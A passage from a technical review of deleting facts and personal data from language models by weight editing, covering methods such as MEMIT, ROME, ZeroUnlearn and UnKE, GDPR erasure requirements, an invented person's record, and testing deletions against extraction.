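| 4 | 20 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 16 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 10 | 0.14 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.83 |

Merging pairs of questions didn't help. With four or five questions per edit, MEMIT performed about as well as AlphaEdit did on the same 80 questions without merging (0.11 forgotten, 0.75 retained). With ten questions per edit, most of the forgetting was gone. The authors attribute this to the longer prompts, which they say are harder for the model to retain.

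The smaller number of edits does not fully explain the improvement. When the team deleted 20 questions with 20 separate edits, MEMIT's retained score was 0.21, but it was 0.71 after 20 merged edits covering 80 questions. Something about the merged prompt must also matter.

What the key represents depends on where the method reads it, and the paper doesn't report this. The team ran the editors through EasyEdit, a public toolkit, with mostly default settings, so each edit presumably still had a subject. Suppose the merged prompt is "Who wrote Romeo and Juliet? Who wrote Pride and Prejudice?" If the method reads the key at the last token of "Pride and Prejudice", the key represents that book, with the earlier question as context, and *Romeo and Juliet* has no key of its own.

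The results are hard to reconcile with the view that each direction of key space belongs to one subject. Sixteen edits can change each edited matrix along at most 16 directions, so on that view 64 of the 80 questions would have no edit aimed at them. Yet the model forgot the answers to nearly all 80. The edits could have affected the other 64 by accident, but then they should also have damaged the answers to the retained questions, which are of the same kind.

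It is also possible that the test merged the questions, and if so, it would show little about how the model answers them one at a time. The paper does not specify this either. Asking each question separately, and recording whether it had come first or last in its merged prompt, would largely settle the matter.

Query merging doesn't need a separate object for each fact, and it blurs the relation because one prompt now contains several relations. But the update still needs a source for its key. On the evidence so far, query merging looks more like a way to pack several triples into one edit than an alternative to triples. Showing otherwise would require a result with a known key position.

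### How far a deletion spreads

If an edit acts on a response rather than a fact, it matters a great deal which other responses change with it. Hossain and Kagal tested this on TOFU with Llama 2 in *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They tried to delete 20 of its 200 invented authors with one edit for each of the 400 questions about them.

Of the three editors tested, only ROME uses a closed-form update. IKE adds examples to the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged, and WISE stores its edits in a separate memory. ROME worked best with the target "dummy", a single meaningless word. The table compares ROME's ROUGE scores with those of the reference model, which was trained only on the other 180 authors.

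| Questions about | Reference model | After ROME |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 deleted authors | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| The 180 other invented authors | 0.98 | 0.09 |
| Real authors | 0.92 | 0.13 |
| World facts | 0.90 | 0.63 |

The damage was greatest for the questions most like the deleted ones. The model lost about 90% of its score on the other invented authors and 86% on real authors, but only 30% on world facts. This suggests that the edits attached "dummy" to something common to authors, or to questions about them, rather than to 20 individuals. When asked about the genre of one author's books, the edited model repeated "dummy" over and over.

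The reference model scored 0.41 on authors it had never encountered. When answers are full sentences, a model can score well above zero by repeating the author's name and other words from the question. A score of 0.04 is therefore not better than 0.41 if the aim is a model that behaves as though it had never learned about these people.

TOFU has a separate test for that. It compares how much more probability each model assigns to right answers than to wrong ones, and a p-value above 0.05 means the test found no significant difference between the edited model and the reference. ROME with "dummy" passed at 0.12. But a model that no longer assigns more probability to right answers about any author could also pass, so the result is weak evidence of a precise deletion.

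The other two targets were sentences, either an incorrect answer or an "avoidant" one that declines to answer and offers a fact about someone else. With these, ROME produced gibberish. It achieved the intended output on fewer than one in ten of the edited questions, compared with 98.5% when the target was "dummy". Hossain and Kagal attribute this failure to the complexity of the targets and the number of edits.

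The way TOFU groups its questions may also be part of the reason the sentence-long targets failed. All 20 questions about one author have the same subject, so ROME probably wrote 20 different sentences to nearly the same key, whereas the target "dummy" was the same each time. If so, a forget set with one question per author would test ROME more fairly.

IKE with incorrect answers also passed the forgetting test, at 0.25, and did less damage to other knowledge. But it only changes the prompt, so anyone with access to the weights could still extract the facts. WISE preserved other knowledge very well, mainly because its edits did not affect the text the model generated.

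### ZeroUnlearn

ZeroUnlearn, the method from Lin and colleagues, takes a list of triples and, like ROME, reads the key at the subject token. It isn't designed to handle sentence-long answers. One of its test sets, MQuAKE, consists of questions that require several steps of reasoning, so the team first split each one into single-step questions with one fact each.

The update multiplies the old weights W₀ by a matrix D, where

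D = P (Vₙ Kₓᵀ + W₀ K Kᵀ + W₀) W₀ᵀ [W₀ (Kₓ Kₓᵀ + K Kᵀ + I) W₀ᵀ]⁻¹

- Kₓ again holds the keys to delete, and Vₙ holds the neutral values that should replace their old ones.
- K holds the keys of 100,000 sampled entries that stand for general knowledge.
- I is the identity matrix, which comes from a penalty on large changes to the weights.
- P removes from any vector the part that lies in the directions of the old outputs, W₀ Kₓ.

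Without P, this would be a least-squares compromise much like MEMIT's. P does the erasing, but it acts on outputs, whatever the key was.

Suppose the layer in the earlier toy example has a third input, so that W₀ has rows (2, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 0), and we delete the key (1, 0, 0), whose output is (2, 0). The key (0, 0, 1) has no overlap with the deleted key, but its output, (1, 0), points in the same direction as the deleted key's output. MEMIT leaves the output (1, 0) unchanged, but ZeroUnlearn reduces it to (0, 0) because P removes the first output direction for every key.

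The experiments are consistent with this. Lin and colleagues deleted 50 facts at a time from Qwen 3 (4 billion parameters) and averaged over ten random draws. The table shows the average probability, in percent, that the model gave to the correct answers. "Neighbours" are related questions whose answers should stay the same.

| Method | CounterFact: deleted | Reworded | Neighbours | zsRE: deleted | Neighbours |
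|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4 | 14.1 | 12.8 | 30.6 | 27.7 |
| ROME | 14.2 | 13.9 | 13.1 | 30.7 | 27.7 |
| MEMIT | 0.8 | 3.8 | 12.8 | 29.0 | 27.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.6 | 2.6 | 12.5 | 28.5 | 27.8 |
| ZeroUnlearn | 0.0 | 2.2 | 9.4 | 25.4 | 27.3 |

On CounterFact, ZeroUnlearn erased slightly more than MEMIT and AlphaEdit, but it lowered the probability of neighbouring facts by about a quarter, while the two older methods left it almost unchanged. The loss grows with the number of facts deleted. On Llama 3.2, the probability of neighbouring facts was 20.6% after the closed-form version deleted 10 facts and 12.2% after it deleted 1,000. Deletion also became less thorough, as the target facts kept a probability of 6.7% after 1,000 deletions, up from 0.4% after 50.

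ROME's row is puzzling because ROME changed almost nothing here, yet it destroyed Llama 2 after 20 edits in the experiments by Li and colleagues. The different models and targets could account for some of the gap, but results this close to the unedited model suggest that most of ROME's edits never took lasting effect in this setup, so it is a poor baseline for judging ZeroUnlearn.

zsRE, with its question prompts, is closer to the benchmarks in this section, but no method made much difference there. One possible reason is that the score averages over the tokens of an answer. An edit that makes the model end its text immediately acts mainly on the first token. If the test then supplies that token and asks for the next, the rest of a name like "Shakespeare" can remain easy to predict.

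The choice of replacement hardly mattered. "I don't know.", "Hello." and ending the text all left between 0.2% and 1% on CounterFact and about 27% on zsRE.

The team also tested the methods on RWKU, a benchmark of real-world knowledge with three levels of difficulty. Llama 3.2 gave the answers an average probability of 39% to 40% before deletion. AlphaEdit reduced this to between 35.5% and 37.5%, and ZeroUnlearn to between 34% and 35.7%. Only gradient ascent brought the probability close to zero, and it destroyed the model's ability to write ordinary text.

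## Deleting one person's record

Someone who wants a language model to forget them will probably give their name and ask for everything about them to be deleted, rather than submit a list of triples. European law frames the request in much the same way.

### What the law requires

Article 17 of the GDPR, *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)*, gives people the right, on certain grounds, to have an organisation erase "personal data concerning him or her". *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists several grounds, including that the organisation no longer needs the data, that the person has withdrawn consent, and that the processing was unlawful. ISW Legal's *Chapter 3 · Rights of the Data Subject* notes exceptions for legal obligations, the public interest and free expression. A valid request may therefore cover some facts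 about a person and not others.

Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates Europe's national regulators, applied this definition to trained models in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024). According to the EDPB, personal data may be "absorbed" in a model's parameters, in a form that looks nothing like the original text but still allows someone to recover it. The recovered data may be inaccurate, so a false statement about someone also counts as personal data.

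The Opinion also contains a test for when a model is anonymous and so outside the GDPR. For every person in the training data, there must be an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract their data directly from the model, or that queries could produce it, on purpose or by accident. Regulators have to consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data. They should consider direct access to the model, and may demand more testing of a public model than of one that only employees can use.

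The EDPB wrote the test for whole models, not as a standard for individual erasure requests. Still, the obvious way to judge whether one person's data has been removed from a model is to apply the test's two conditions to that person.

In its July 2026 draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, which could change after public consultation, the EDPB concedes that "personal data cannot be easily deleted from a model" after training. For especially sensitive data, such as data about health or political opinions, it expects developers to immediately stop a system from revealing the information, for example with output filters, and to consider unlearning in the longer term. If unlearning algorithms can one day guarantee deletion, the board would accept them as a possible alternative to filters or retraining.

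The other draft concerns anonymisation. According to Hunton's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Anonymous Data, Web Scraping, and Blockchain*, information can relate to a person through its content, purpose or effect, and data pass the strictest version of the test only if nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to another record of the same person, or draw a specific and meaningful inference from it. Mondaq's *The EDPB’s Anonymisation Standard* adds that removing names and numbers will rarely be enough.

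*Regulating the Irreversible* (National Law Review, 2026) points out that output filters only hide data, which stay in the weights. Search engines can verifiably remove a result for one person on request, and the commentary argues that a trained model offers nothing comparable. It slightly overstates the EDPB's position by turning "cannot be easily deleted" into "cannot really be deleted". But it identifies what a closed-form method would have to provide, which is verifiable deletion for one person on request.

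### An invented record

Suppose a model has learned ten things about Ines Talvorn, an invented engineer, and she asks the developer to erase them all.

| Item | What the model learned | Fit with a triple |
|---|---|---|
| Profession | She is a structural engineer | Clean |
| Employer | She works for Corrin Bridges | Clean |
| Birthplace | She was born in Harnby | Clean |
| False accusation | A forum post claims that she forged inspection reports | Clean, but false |
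| News event | A story about a ferry fire names her as the passenger who rescued two children | The subject is the fire |
| Biography | A life of the politician Oskar Drem says that he resigned after she published his emails | The subject is Drem |
| Nickname | Climbers on a forum discuss the knee surgery of "Tally", which is her nickname | The subject is "Tally" |
| Home address | 14 Quarry Lane, Harnby | A string |
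| Phone number | 020 7946 0182 | A string |
| Email address | ines@corrin-bridges.example | A string |

The profession, employer and birthplace are like the Wikidata entries that LAW deleted. The accusation also has a subject, a relation and an object, and the equation works the same way whether a statement is true or false. Choosing the target is difficult. A denial would keep the accusation in the model's answers, and a refusal that mentions inspection reports would hint at it. A stock "I don't know" avoids both problems, but Li and colleagues found that such refusals generalised badly.

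The wording of the triple also matters here. If the forget set contains (Ines Talvorn, forged, inspection reports), the model may still answer a question about what people have accused her of. The answer would be true, and it may do her just as much harm.

An address or phone number can be written as a triple, such as (Ines Talvorn, phone number, 020 7946 0182). But the model may produce the number without relying on that relation, because it has memorised a passage of text containing the number.

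Nobody has this table in a real case. The EDPB acknowledges that developers may struggle to determine whose data, and which data, their scraped training sets contain. If a developer does not need to identify individuals, the GDPR lets it ask the person for more information before acting on a request. Talvorn can list what she remembers, but she may never have read Drem's biography. To have the posts about her knee surgery removed, she must tell the developer that she is Tally, which it may not have known.

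### Why edits to one person collide

Text after a name doesn't affect the name's key, so the key at the end of "Ines Talvorn" is the same in "Ines Talvorn's profession is" and "Ines Talvorn's phone number is". A matrix returns the same output whenever it gets the same input, so no weight change can give these two prompts different values at that token.

MEMIT's equation resolves the conflict by averaging. Suppose a batch contains n edits that all have the key k, with targets v₁ to vₙ. The term Kₑ Kₑᵀ becomes n k kᵀ, and R Kₑᵀ becomes n (v̄ − W₀k) kᵀ, where v̄ is the average of the targets. Putting these into the equation gives the layer's new output for k:

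(W₀ + Δ)k = W₀k + [nq / (1 + nq)] (v̄ − W₀k), where q = kᵀ (K Kᵀ)⁻¹ k

The number q is large when the old keys have only small components in the direction of k. The output depends on the targets only through their average. As n grows, the fraction in square brackets approaches 1 and the output approaches that average.

In one example, a layer has zero initial weights, K Kᵀ is 0.1 times the identity, and two edits share the key (1, 0) but have the targets (4, 0) and (0, 4). The average target is (2, 2), q is 10 and n is 2, so the fraction is 20/21 and the layer returns about (1.9, 1.9), which matches neither target. Either edit alone would have brought the output much closer to its target, with about 3.6 where the target has 4.

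With ROME, the second edit would simply overwrite the first, and both prompts would get (0, 4).

*MEMIT-Merge* (Dong, Shen and Xia, 2025) measured how much it matters in real models whether edited facts share a subject. The researchers collected 100 relations that Wikidata uses for people, such as father or doctoral advisor, and chose one object for each. One dataset attached all 100 facts to the name John Smith, and the other gave each fact to a different person. The researchers inserted these false facts and tested whether the model then gave the new answers.

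MEMIT's success rate hardly depended on the batch size when the edits were about 100 different people. When all the edits were about John Smith, it fell sharply at two edits per batch and was below 50% at ten. The table shows the success rates with all 100 edits in one batch.

| Model | MEMIT, 100 people | MEMIT, one person | MEMIT-Merge, one person | MEMIT-Merge, one person, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
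| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.44 |

The team's remedy, MEMIT-Merge, groups the edits by subject and searches for one value vector that works for the whole group, minimising the sum of −log P(oⱼ | s, rⱼ) over all the group's relations rⱼ and objects oⱼ. This can succeed where averaging fails because the later layers also process the relation. A single vector at "John Smith" can lead to "basketball" after "plays" and to "England" after "comes from" if the search accounts for both prompts. Vectors found in separate searches are not guaranteed to do this once the equation averages them.

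According to the abstract, the method's success rate is above 90% where MEMIT's is about 50%, but with 100 facts the method's rate was between 51% and 71%. A single vector apparently can't hold that many facts, at least not with this search. Smaller batches are more relevant to a record of ten items, and on those the method kept much more of its success than MEMIT did.

Fine-tuning a single layer did about as well on one person as on 100 people (0.52 and 0.47 for GPT-J, 0.67 and 0.73 for Llama 3). This supports the diagnosis that the shared key causes the collapse. But the method is a poor alternative because it damaged most of the unrelated facts in both models.

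### One refusal for the whole record

Deletion seems to avoid the collision because every fact can have the same target. In the toy layer, if both edits aim for a refusal value of (0, 4), their average is also (0, 4), and the output is (0, 3.8), which is closer to the target than a single edit gets. In a real model, the two searches would find slightly different vectors for the same refusal because the prompts differ, but the vectors should be similar enough to average without much loss.

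One stock refusal has an advantage over the tailored refusals that Li and colleagues recommend. If the model has to say one thing about Talvorn's phone number and another about her employer, the edits have different targets and compete with each other. The merged search would probably help, but Dong and colleagues tested it only for insertion.

If Talvorn wants everything about her deleted, the shared key is an advantage. One edit at her name could stop the model from answering questions about facts that nobody listed, as long as those questions also lead to the key for her name. Deleting triple by triple would cover only the listed facts.

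Deleting a person's record is harder when some facts about them must be kept. Suppose Talvorn is the chief engineer of a public bridge, and the developer decides that her profession is a matter of public interest but her phone number is not. Both facts use the key (1, 0). Suppose the layer currently outputs (4, 0) for that key, and later layers use this output to work out the profession or the phone number, depending on the question. Editing the phone number towards the refusal value (0, 4) changes the output to about (0.4, 3.6). Because the question about her profession uses the same key, it now gets that output too.

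The preservation term can't separate the phone number from the profession either. Adding the profession to K Kᵀ with the same weight as the edit gives an output of (2.1, 1.9) for both questions, roughly halfway between answering and refusing. A heavier weight would protect the phone number along with the profession. If AlphaEdit protected the key to keep the profession, it couldn't change the phone number at all.

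MEMIT-Merge might be adapted to this problem by searching for a single vector that makes the model refuse the prompts to delete and give its old answers to the prompts to retain. This would also require a list of everything about the person that should stay, and the drop in success with 100 facts suggests that it would work only if the two lists together were short. Nobody appears to have tested this version.

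The existing evaluations couldn't have revealed the problem. Dong and colleagues checked the capital of America and the same relations for other people, such as Paul's father after an edit to John's father. They edited all 100 of John Smith's facts, which left no unedited facts about him to test. TOFU tests the deletion of whole authors, so it doesn't test keeping part of a person's record either. A suitable test would delete five facts about each person and measure whether the model retains the other fifteen.

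Putting the relation before the name partly separates the keys of different facts about one person, because text that comes before a name affects its key. In Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, the average distance between the keys of different facts about John Smith was 0 when the prompt opened with his name, but 10.5 when the relation came first, as in "The name of the father of John Smith is". The keys of different people were about 26 apart in either order. Dong and colleagues found that edits succeeded more often when the keys in a batch were further apart.

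So a developer could delete the answer to "The phone number of Ines Talvorn is" with less harm to the answer to "The profession of Ines Talvorn is". But the prompt "Ines Talvorn's phone number" leads to a different key, which the edit may not fully reach. Editing that prompt as well would bring back the problem of the shared key. The reworded tests in the table used this change of word order, and MEMIT-Merge lost about 40% of its success on them.

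### Facts under other names

The biography of Oskar Drem contains the sentence "Oskar Drem resigned after Ines Talvorn published his emails." When this sentence is written as a triple, Drem is the subject and the object mentions Talvorn. Editing the key at "Ines Talvorn" may not change how the model completes "Oskar Drem resigned after". To change that completion, the developer has to edit Drem's key.

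Drem hasn't asked for anything to be deleted. A refusal at his key could spread to his party, career and date of birth, just as a refusal about Talvorn's phone number spreads to her profession. A harmless ending, such as "Oskar Drem resigned after a scandal", would be a better target, but the developer would then be adding a claim about Drem to protect Talvorn. It is also unclear whether the remark must be deleted at all, since it concerns both of them and free expression may weigh more heavily in a published biography than in a forum post.

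The fact about the ferry fire is harder to find than to edit. The news story may give her name only once, so the likely prompt is "The passenger who rescued two children from the Harnby ferry was", with its key at the ferry or the passenger. The model might also answer a question by describing "an engineer from Harnby who worked for Corrin Bridges" without printing "Talvorn". That description would still be personal data under the GDPR if it identified her, but a test that searches the output for her name would miss it.

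A nickname has its own last token and so its own key. If the model has learned that Tally is Ines Talvorn, an earlier layer may have brought the two names' vectors closer together before they reach an edited layer. Otherwise, the forum posts form a separate record. Dong and colleagues' distances don't settle this, because all their prompts about one person used the same spelling of the name. The cautious choice is to edit each alias separately and test all of them, but editing "Tally" could also affect its use as a word for a count or as other people's nickname.

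Shared names cause the reverse problem. A refusal keyed to "John Smith" applies to every John Smith the model has information about. Adding context before the name, such as "the Harnby engineer John Smith", changes the key, but this helps only when users include that context.

Name-based edits have a legal parallel. In *GC & Others*, a 2019 case about search engines, the Court of Justice of the European Union linked the operator's duties to the results of searches for a person's name, and to checks made at that person's request. The page behind a removed result generally stays online, and other searches may still find it. Similarly, an edit at Talvorn's name blocks lookups by that name but leaves Drem's biography unchanged.

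That might be a reasonable outcome for some requests, but the EDPB treats the judgment as relevant only to sensitive data that a developer collected incidentally. It also expects measures against extraction from the model. The posts about Tally's surgery are health data, and blocking questions about Ines Talvorn would not protect them.

### Phone numbers and addresses

Suppose the model was trained on hundreds of emails that ended "Ines Talvorn, Corrin Bridges, Tel. 020 7946 0182". Given everything up to "Tel.", it may continue with the number because it has memorised the passage. The name nearest the number is the company's, and an attacker could leave Talvorn's name out of the prompt. A triple with Talvorn as its subject identifies whose number it is, but not the text that leads the model to produce it.

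As with a long name, blocking the first token of a phone number may leave the rest easy to predict for anyone who supplies the beginning, and an area code is easy to guess. The reverse question, "Whose number is 020 7946 0182?", has the number as its subject and Talvorn as its object, so it needs a separate edit.

Researchers have therefore tried other units for this kind of data, such as the tokens of the sensitive string. Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov (2024) designed REVS, which finds the MLP neurons that contribute most to predicting those tokens and edits these neurons until the tokens rank low among the model's possible continuations. They tested it on email and web addresses that models had memorised during ordinary training, and on invented social security numbers they had taught the models.

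Private Memorization Editing (Ruzzetti et al., 2025) uses a memorised passage as its unit of deletion, made up of personal data and the text before it. The method finds passages that the model reproduces, then edits the model so that the earlier text no longer leads it to produce the personal data. In some set-ups, this reduced the success of extraction attacks to zero.

Neither approach needs a subject, so both suit a signature block much better than ROME or MEMIT. They also have gaps that a triple would cover. REVS may lower the tokens of an address while leaving the model able to describe the house. Private Memorization Editing requires the developer to know which training text triggers the leak, so it leaves any passage nobody tried unchanged. Phone numbers are difficult for any method that acts on tokens, because all numbers are made from the same small set of tokens, and suppressing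 those too widely would affect ordinary numbers.

The developer needs the exact string to delete it, and again for every later test. A company asked to forget a person's phone number may therefore have to keep the number on file.

### Testing against extraction

Later work has found that the weakness Patil, Hase and Bansal exposed in 2023, that edited-out answers often remain extractable, isn't confined to model editing. In a survey of research up to mid-2026, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, sort the results of unlearning by how deep they go:

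- Behavioural suppression stops the model from expressing the information under ordinary prompts.
- Representation-level attenuation also weakens the information in the model's internal vectors.
- True forgetting makes the model equivalent to one that never trained on the material.

One review, which focused on gradient-based unlearning, found that none of the method families it covered achieves true forgetting. It also criticised localised editing for assuming that the knowledge can be isolated cleanly, when this is only approximately true at scale. The usual benchmarks, including TOFU, detect suppression well but can't certify that a model has lost the information.

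For memorised personal details, Shankar and colleagues consider attenuation the minimum useful defence. They assume an attacker who knows the model's architecture and can test whether particular data were in the training set, or can train the model on a small related dataset to recover what it seemed to have forgotten. Such an attack is realistic for any model whose weights are public. A refusal edit faces a weaker attacker when users can reach the model only through a company's website.

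The law doesn't clearly require true forgetting, meaning equivalence to a retrained model. A model could fall short of that and still make extraction of a person's data very unlikely. A model retrained without Talvorn's web pages might still reveal something about her that it could infer from other people's pages. The Opinion's test is whether anyone can obtain the data by reasonable means, so the attacks to run depend on who will have access to the model.

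A serious test of Talvorn's record would go beyond the ten prompts used in the edits. It would include prompts that put the relation before the name as well as after it, ask about Tally, identify her through Drem and the ferry, and give the model the start of her email signature. If the weights are public, it would also include retraining the model on a few documents about other engineers in Harnby. The EDPB warns regulators that even a successful test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks it covered.

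## Deleting a passage of free text

Suppose a newspaper asks a developer to remove one of its articles from a language model. The request identifies a document but doesn't list the facts to delete. Wang and colleagues, who designed LAW, expected deletion from plain text to be harder than deletion from triples. One reason is that the request can mean several things.

### Wording, facts and content

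The newspaper may object only to the wording. Copyright generally protects how an article expresses facts rather than the facts themselves, so a copyright complaint is mainly about the model reproducing the text. If the newspaper withdrew the article because it exposed a witness, the facts must be deleted too, however the model might word them. A novelist may want all of the content deleted, including the plot, the motives and the way one event leads to another, because a close retelling can replace a book for some readers without sharing a sentence with it.

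A model can meet one of these goals without meeting another. It may stop reciting an article but still summarise it, or refuse every question about the article but still complete its sentences from memory.

Here is an invented article, with the triples that a simple extraction program might produce from it.

| Sentence | Likely triple | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| The Velden Museum stands in Lorn. | (Velden Museum, stands in, Lorn) | Nothing |
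| On 4 May, thieves stole its Marrow Cup. | (thieves, stole, Marrow Cup) | The date |
| The museum had not insured the cup. | (Velden Museum, insured, Marrow Cup) | The negation |
| Police arrived late because the alarm had failed. | (police, arrived, late) and (alarm, had, failed) | The cause |
| A former guard says the director knew about the fault. | (director, knew about, fault) | Who said it |
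| An employee may have helped the thieves. | (employee, helped, thieves) | The uncertainty |

A better extractor can keep some of this information. (Velden Museum, had not insured, Marrow Cup) keeps the negation inside the relation, and (former guard, says, the director knew about the fault) keeps the speaker. The cause is harder to keep, since "because" links two triples and is part of neither. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023) give the example of a birthday party, where separate triples for the person, the date and the activities don't convey how these belong together.

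Such losses cause different problems in insertion and deletion. Inserting (director, knew about, fault) teaches the model an accusation as if it were a fact. In deletion, the triple only identifies something the model should stop saying, so a missing word creates no falsehood, but it can leave part of the passage undeleted. Editing the prompt "The Velden Museum insured" may not change the answer to "Was the Marrow Cup insured?", and the date of the theft stays in the model unless somebody writes a prompt that asks for it.

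### Extract-then-edit

The obvious way to use ROME or MEMIT on a document is extract-then-edit, which automatically extracts triples from the text and then edits them. Wu, Wang and their colleagues tested it on DocTER, a benchmark of articles that ChatGPT wrote around false statements such as "The twin city of Lyon is Manila". They reviewed every article by hand and then built two extractors.

One extractor uses standard language tools to split the article into sentences, replace pronouns with the names they stand for, and run an extraction model on each sentence. It keeps only triples whose subject and object are both named entities, and it drops near-duplicates. The other extractor gives the whole article to ChatGPT, then applies the same two filters.

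In the museum article, the entity filter would keep at most the triples about the museum's location and insurance, because the thieves, the police, the guard and the director have no names. In DocTER, ChatGPT's triples included the planted fact for 89% of the documents, compared with 58% for the language tools' triples. Without the entity filter, the tools' triples included it for 64%.

The table shows how often MEMIT then made the new answer more probable than the old one.

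| Triples given to MEMIT | Triples per document | Llama 2 (7B) | InternLM (7B) | Llama 3.1 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clean triple | 1 | 91.7% | 99.6% | 96.3% |
| Extracted by ChatGPT | 10.3 | 22.7% | 62.0% | 23.6% |
| Extracted by language tools | 16.5 | 19.5% | 54.0% | 19.8% |

Wu, Wang and colleagues attribute MEMIT's failures to the quality of the triples. That can't be the whole explanation, because ChatGPT found the planted fact in almost nine out of ten documents and MEMIT still failed on most of them in two of the three models. The shared key is a likely cause, because an article about one person yields many triples with the same subject, and MEMIT averages their targets, as it did with the facts about John Smith.

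*AKEW* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) compares three versions of the same edit: a clean triple, a text containing the fact, and the triples that ChatGPT extracted from that text. Two of its datasets, CounterFact and MQuAKE-CF, pair false facts with paragraphs that ChatGPT wrote about them. The third, WikiUpdate, pairs real changes, such as a new head of government, with Wikipedia summaries. The table gives the accuracy on GPT-J after editing with one fact or text at a time. Fine-tuning and LoRA, which trains small added matrices, are gradient-based. IKE puts the new information in the prompt.

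| Dataset | Method | Clean triple | Raw text | Extracted triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | ROME | 99.6% | n/a | 16.7% |
| CounterFact | MEMIT | 99.5% | n/a | 16.3% |
| CounterFact | Fine-tuning | 98.7% | 2.7% | 21.0% |
| CounterFact | LoRA | 86.0% | 17.9% | 21.2% |
| CounterFact | IKE | 89.6% | 74.2% | 47.1% |
| MQuAKE-CF | ROME | 80.3% | n/a | 16.3% |
| MQuAKE-CF | MEMIT | 81.2% | n/a | 11.9% |
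| MQuAKE-CF | Fine-tuning | 34.0% | 0.2% | 6.7% |
| MQuAKE-CF | LoRA | 76.2% | 19.7% | 22.3% |
| MQuAKE-CF | IKE | 88.8% | 72.9% | 50.0% |
| WikiUpdate | ROME | 99.6% | n/a | 2.3% |
| WikiUpdate | MEMIT | 99.8% | n/a | 2.3% |
| WikiUpdate | Fine-tuning | 5.1% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| WikiUpdate | LoRA | 91.5% | 5.2% | 4.2% |
| WikiUpdate | IKE | 99.1% | 76.1% | 29.4% |

ROME and MEMIT have no scores for raw text because they need a subject. Extraction makes them usable, but they lose most of their accuracy. This also happens on the newer Mistral (7 billion parameters), where MEMIT's accuracy falls from 80% to 10% on CounterFact and from 56% to 0.4% on WikiUpdate. The gradient-based methods did about as badly with the raw text, so the need for triples is not the only obstacle.

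The near-total failure on WikiUpdate may come partly from the direction of the triples. One clean fact in the dataset is (United Kingdom, head of government, Rishi Sunak). ChatGPT extracted (Rishi Sunak, has served as, Prime Minister of the United Kingdom) from the matching text, Sunak's biography. Both triples state the same fact, but the extracted one makes ROME read its key at Sunak's name, while the test question is about the United Kingdom. Biographies tend to make the person the subject, so this mismatch is probably common.

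Wu, Pan and colleagues also examined 100 CounterFact cases in which MEMIT failed with extracted triples. In 22, the failure was due to an incomplete or ambiguous triple. In the other 78, the edit itself failed, and the model gave an irrelevant answer in 59 and the old answer in 19. Someone deleting the old fact might count most of the 59 irrelevant answers as successes.

### Thousands of articles in sequence

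A developer would receive deletion requests over months or years, so the edits would accumulate in the same weights. In *EvoEdit*, Cao, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested this accumulation with insertions. They generated 16,835 short texts, averaging 142 words, from Wikidata entries and altered them so that models could not have seen their contents before. For ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, they extracted triples with Stanford OpenIE. The table shows results for Llama 3 in BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how much an output's short word sequences overlap with those of the right answer.

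| Method | After 100 texts | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 36.2 | 37.9 | 37.6 | 37.5 |
| ROME | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| MEMIT | 36.4 | 34.4 | 25.0 | 15.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 39.5 | 39.5 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Fine-tuning on the text | 59.9 | 60.2 | 60.1 | 60.4 |
| EvoEdit | 64.9 | 65.6 | 64.9 | 64.9 |

After 2,000 texts, the models edited with MEMIT and AlphaEdit answered worse than the unedited model. Cao and his co-authors attribute this to information lost in extraction, but they didn't compare the results with those from clean triples, so they couldn't separate that loss from damage accumulated from editing. The timing suggests that both played a part. After 100 texts, MEMIT scored the same as the unedited model, as one would expect if hardly any of the content had reached the weights. The later fall below the unedited model looks more like damage. Each text also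 yields several triples, so 2,000 texts require many more than 2,000 edits.

EvoEdit trains on the raw text. It adds random noise to the input vectors so that the model relies less on exact wording, then blends the most affected weights with those of the original model and the previous version. The blending protects older knowledge, but in this form it is unsuitable for deletion because the original weights contain the text to be removed.

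### Editors that drop the triple

*Everything is Editable* (Deng, Wei and colleagues, 2024) first tested ROME and MEMIT without the subject, by moving the key from the last token of the subject to the last token of the question. On a set of structured facts, ROME's accuracy fell from 77.9% to 44.1%, and MEMIT's from 74.8% to 37.6%. On reworded questions, accuracy fell to 23.6% for ROME and 27.1% for MEMIT. The equation can still be solved with a last-token key, but the edit is much weaker.

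Their own method, UnKE, takes a question and a long free-form answer, and has three steps:

1. It runs the model on the question and records the vector that layer 7 outputs at the last token.
2. It searches by gradient descent for a replacement vector that makes the remaining layers generate the whole answer.
3. It trains all of layer 7, attention included, to output the replacement vector for that question. Two further terms in the objective hold the layer's outputs steady for a sample of ordinary text and for the earlier tokens of the question.

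Deng et al. call the output of layer 7 the key, because later layers decode it into an answer. In MEMIT's terms it is closer to the target value, and the question's last token, together with everything before it, identifies the item. UnKE's objective resembles MEMIT's compromise between new and old pairs. However, UnKE is not a closed-form method, because it changes a whole non-linear layer, whereas MEMIT changes one matrix, for which least squares has an exact solution.

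A model can recite a passage almost perfectly and still fail most questions about it. After editing with UnKE, Llama 2 reproduced the new answers with a BLEU score of 98.6, compared with 38.7 for ROME and 35.8 for MEMIT. However, it scored only 42.5 out of 100 on separate questions about the facts in those answers. IKE, which had the text in its prompt, scored 94.6 on the facts but only 34.2 on the wording.

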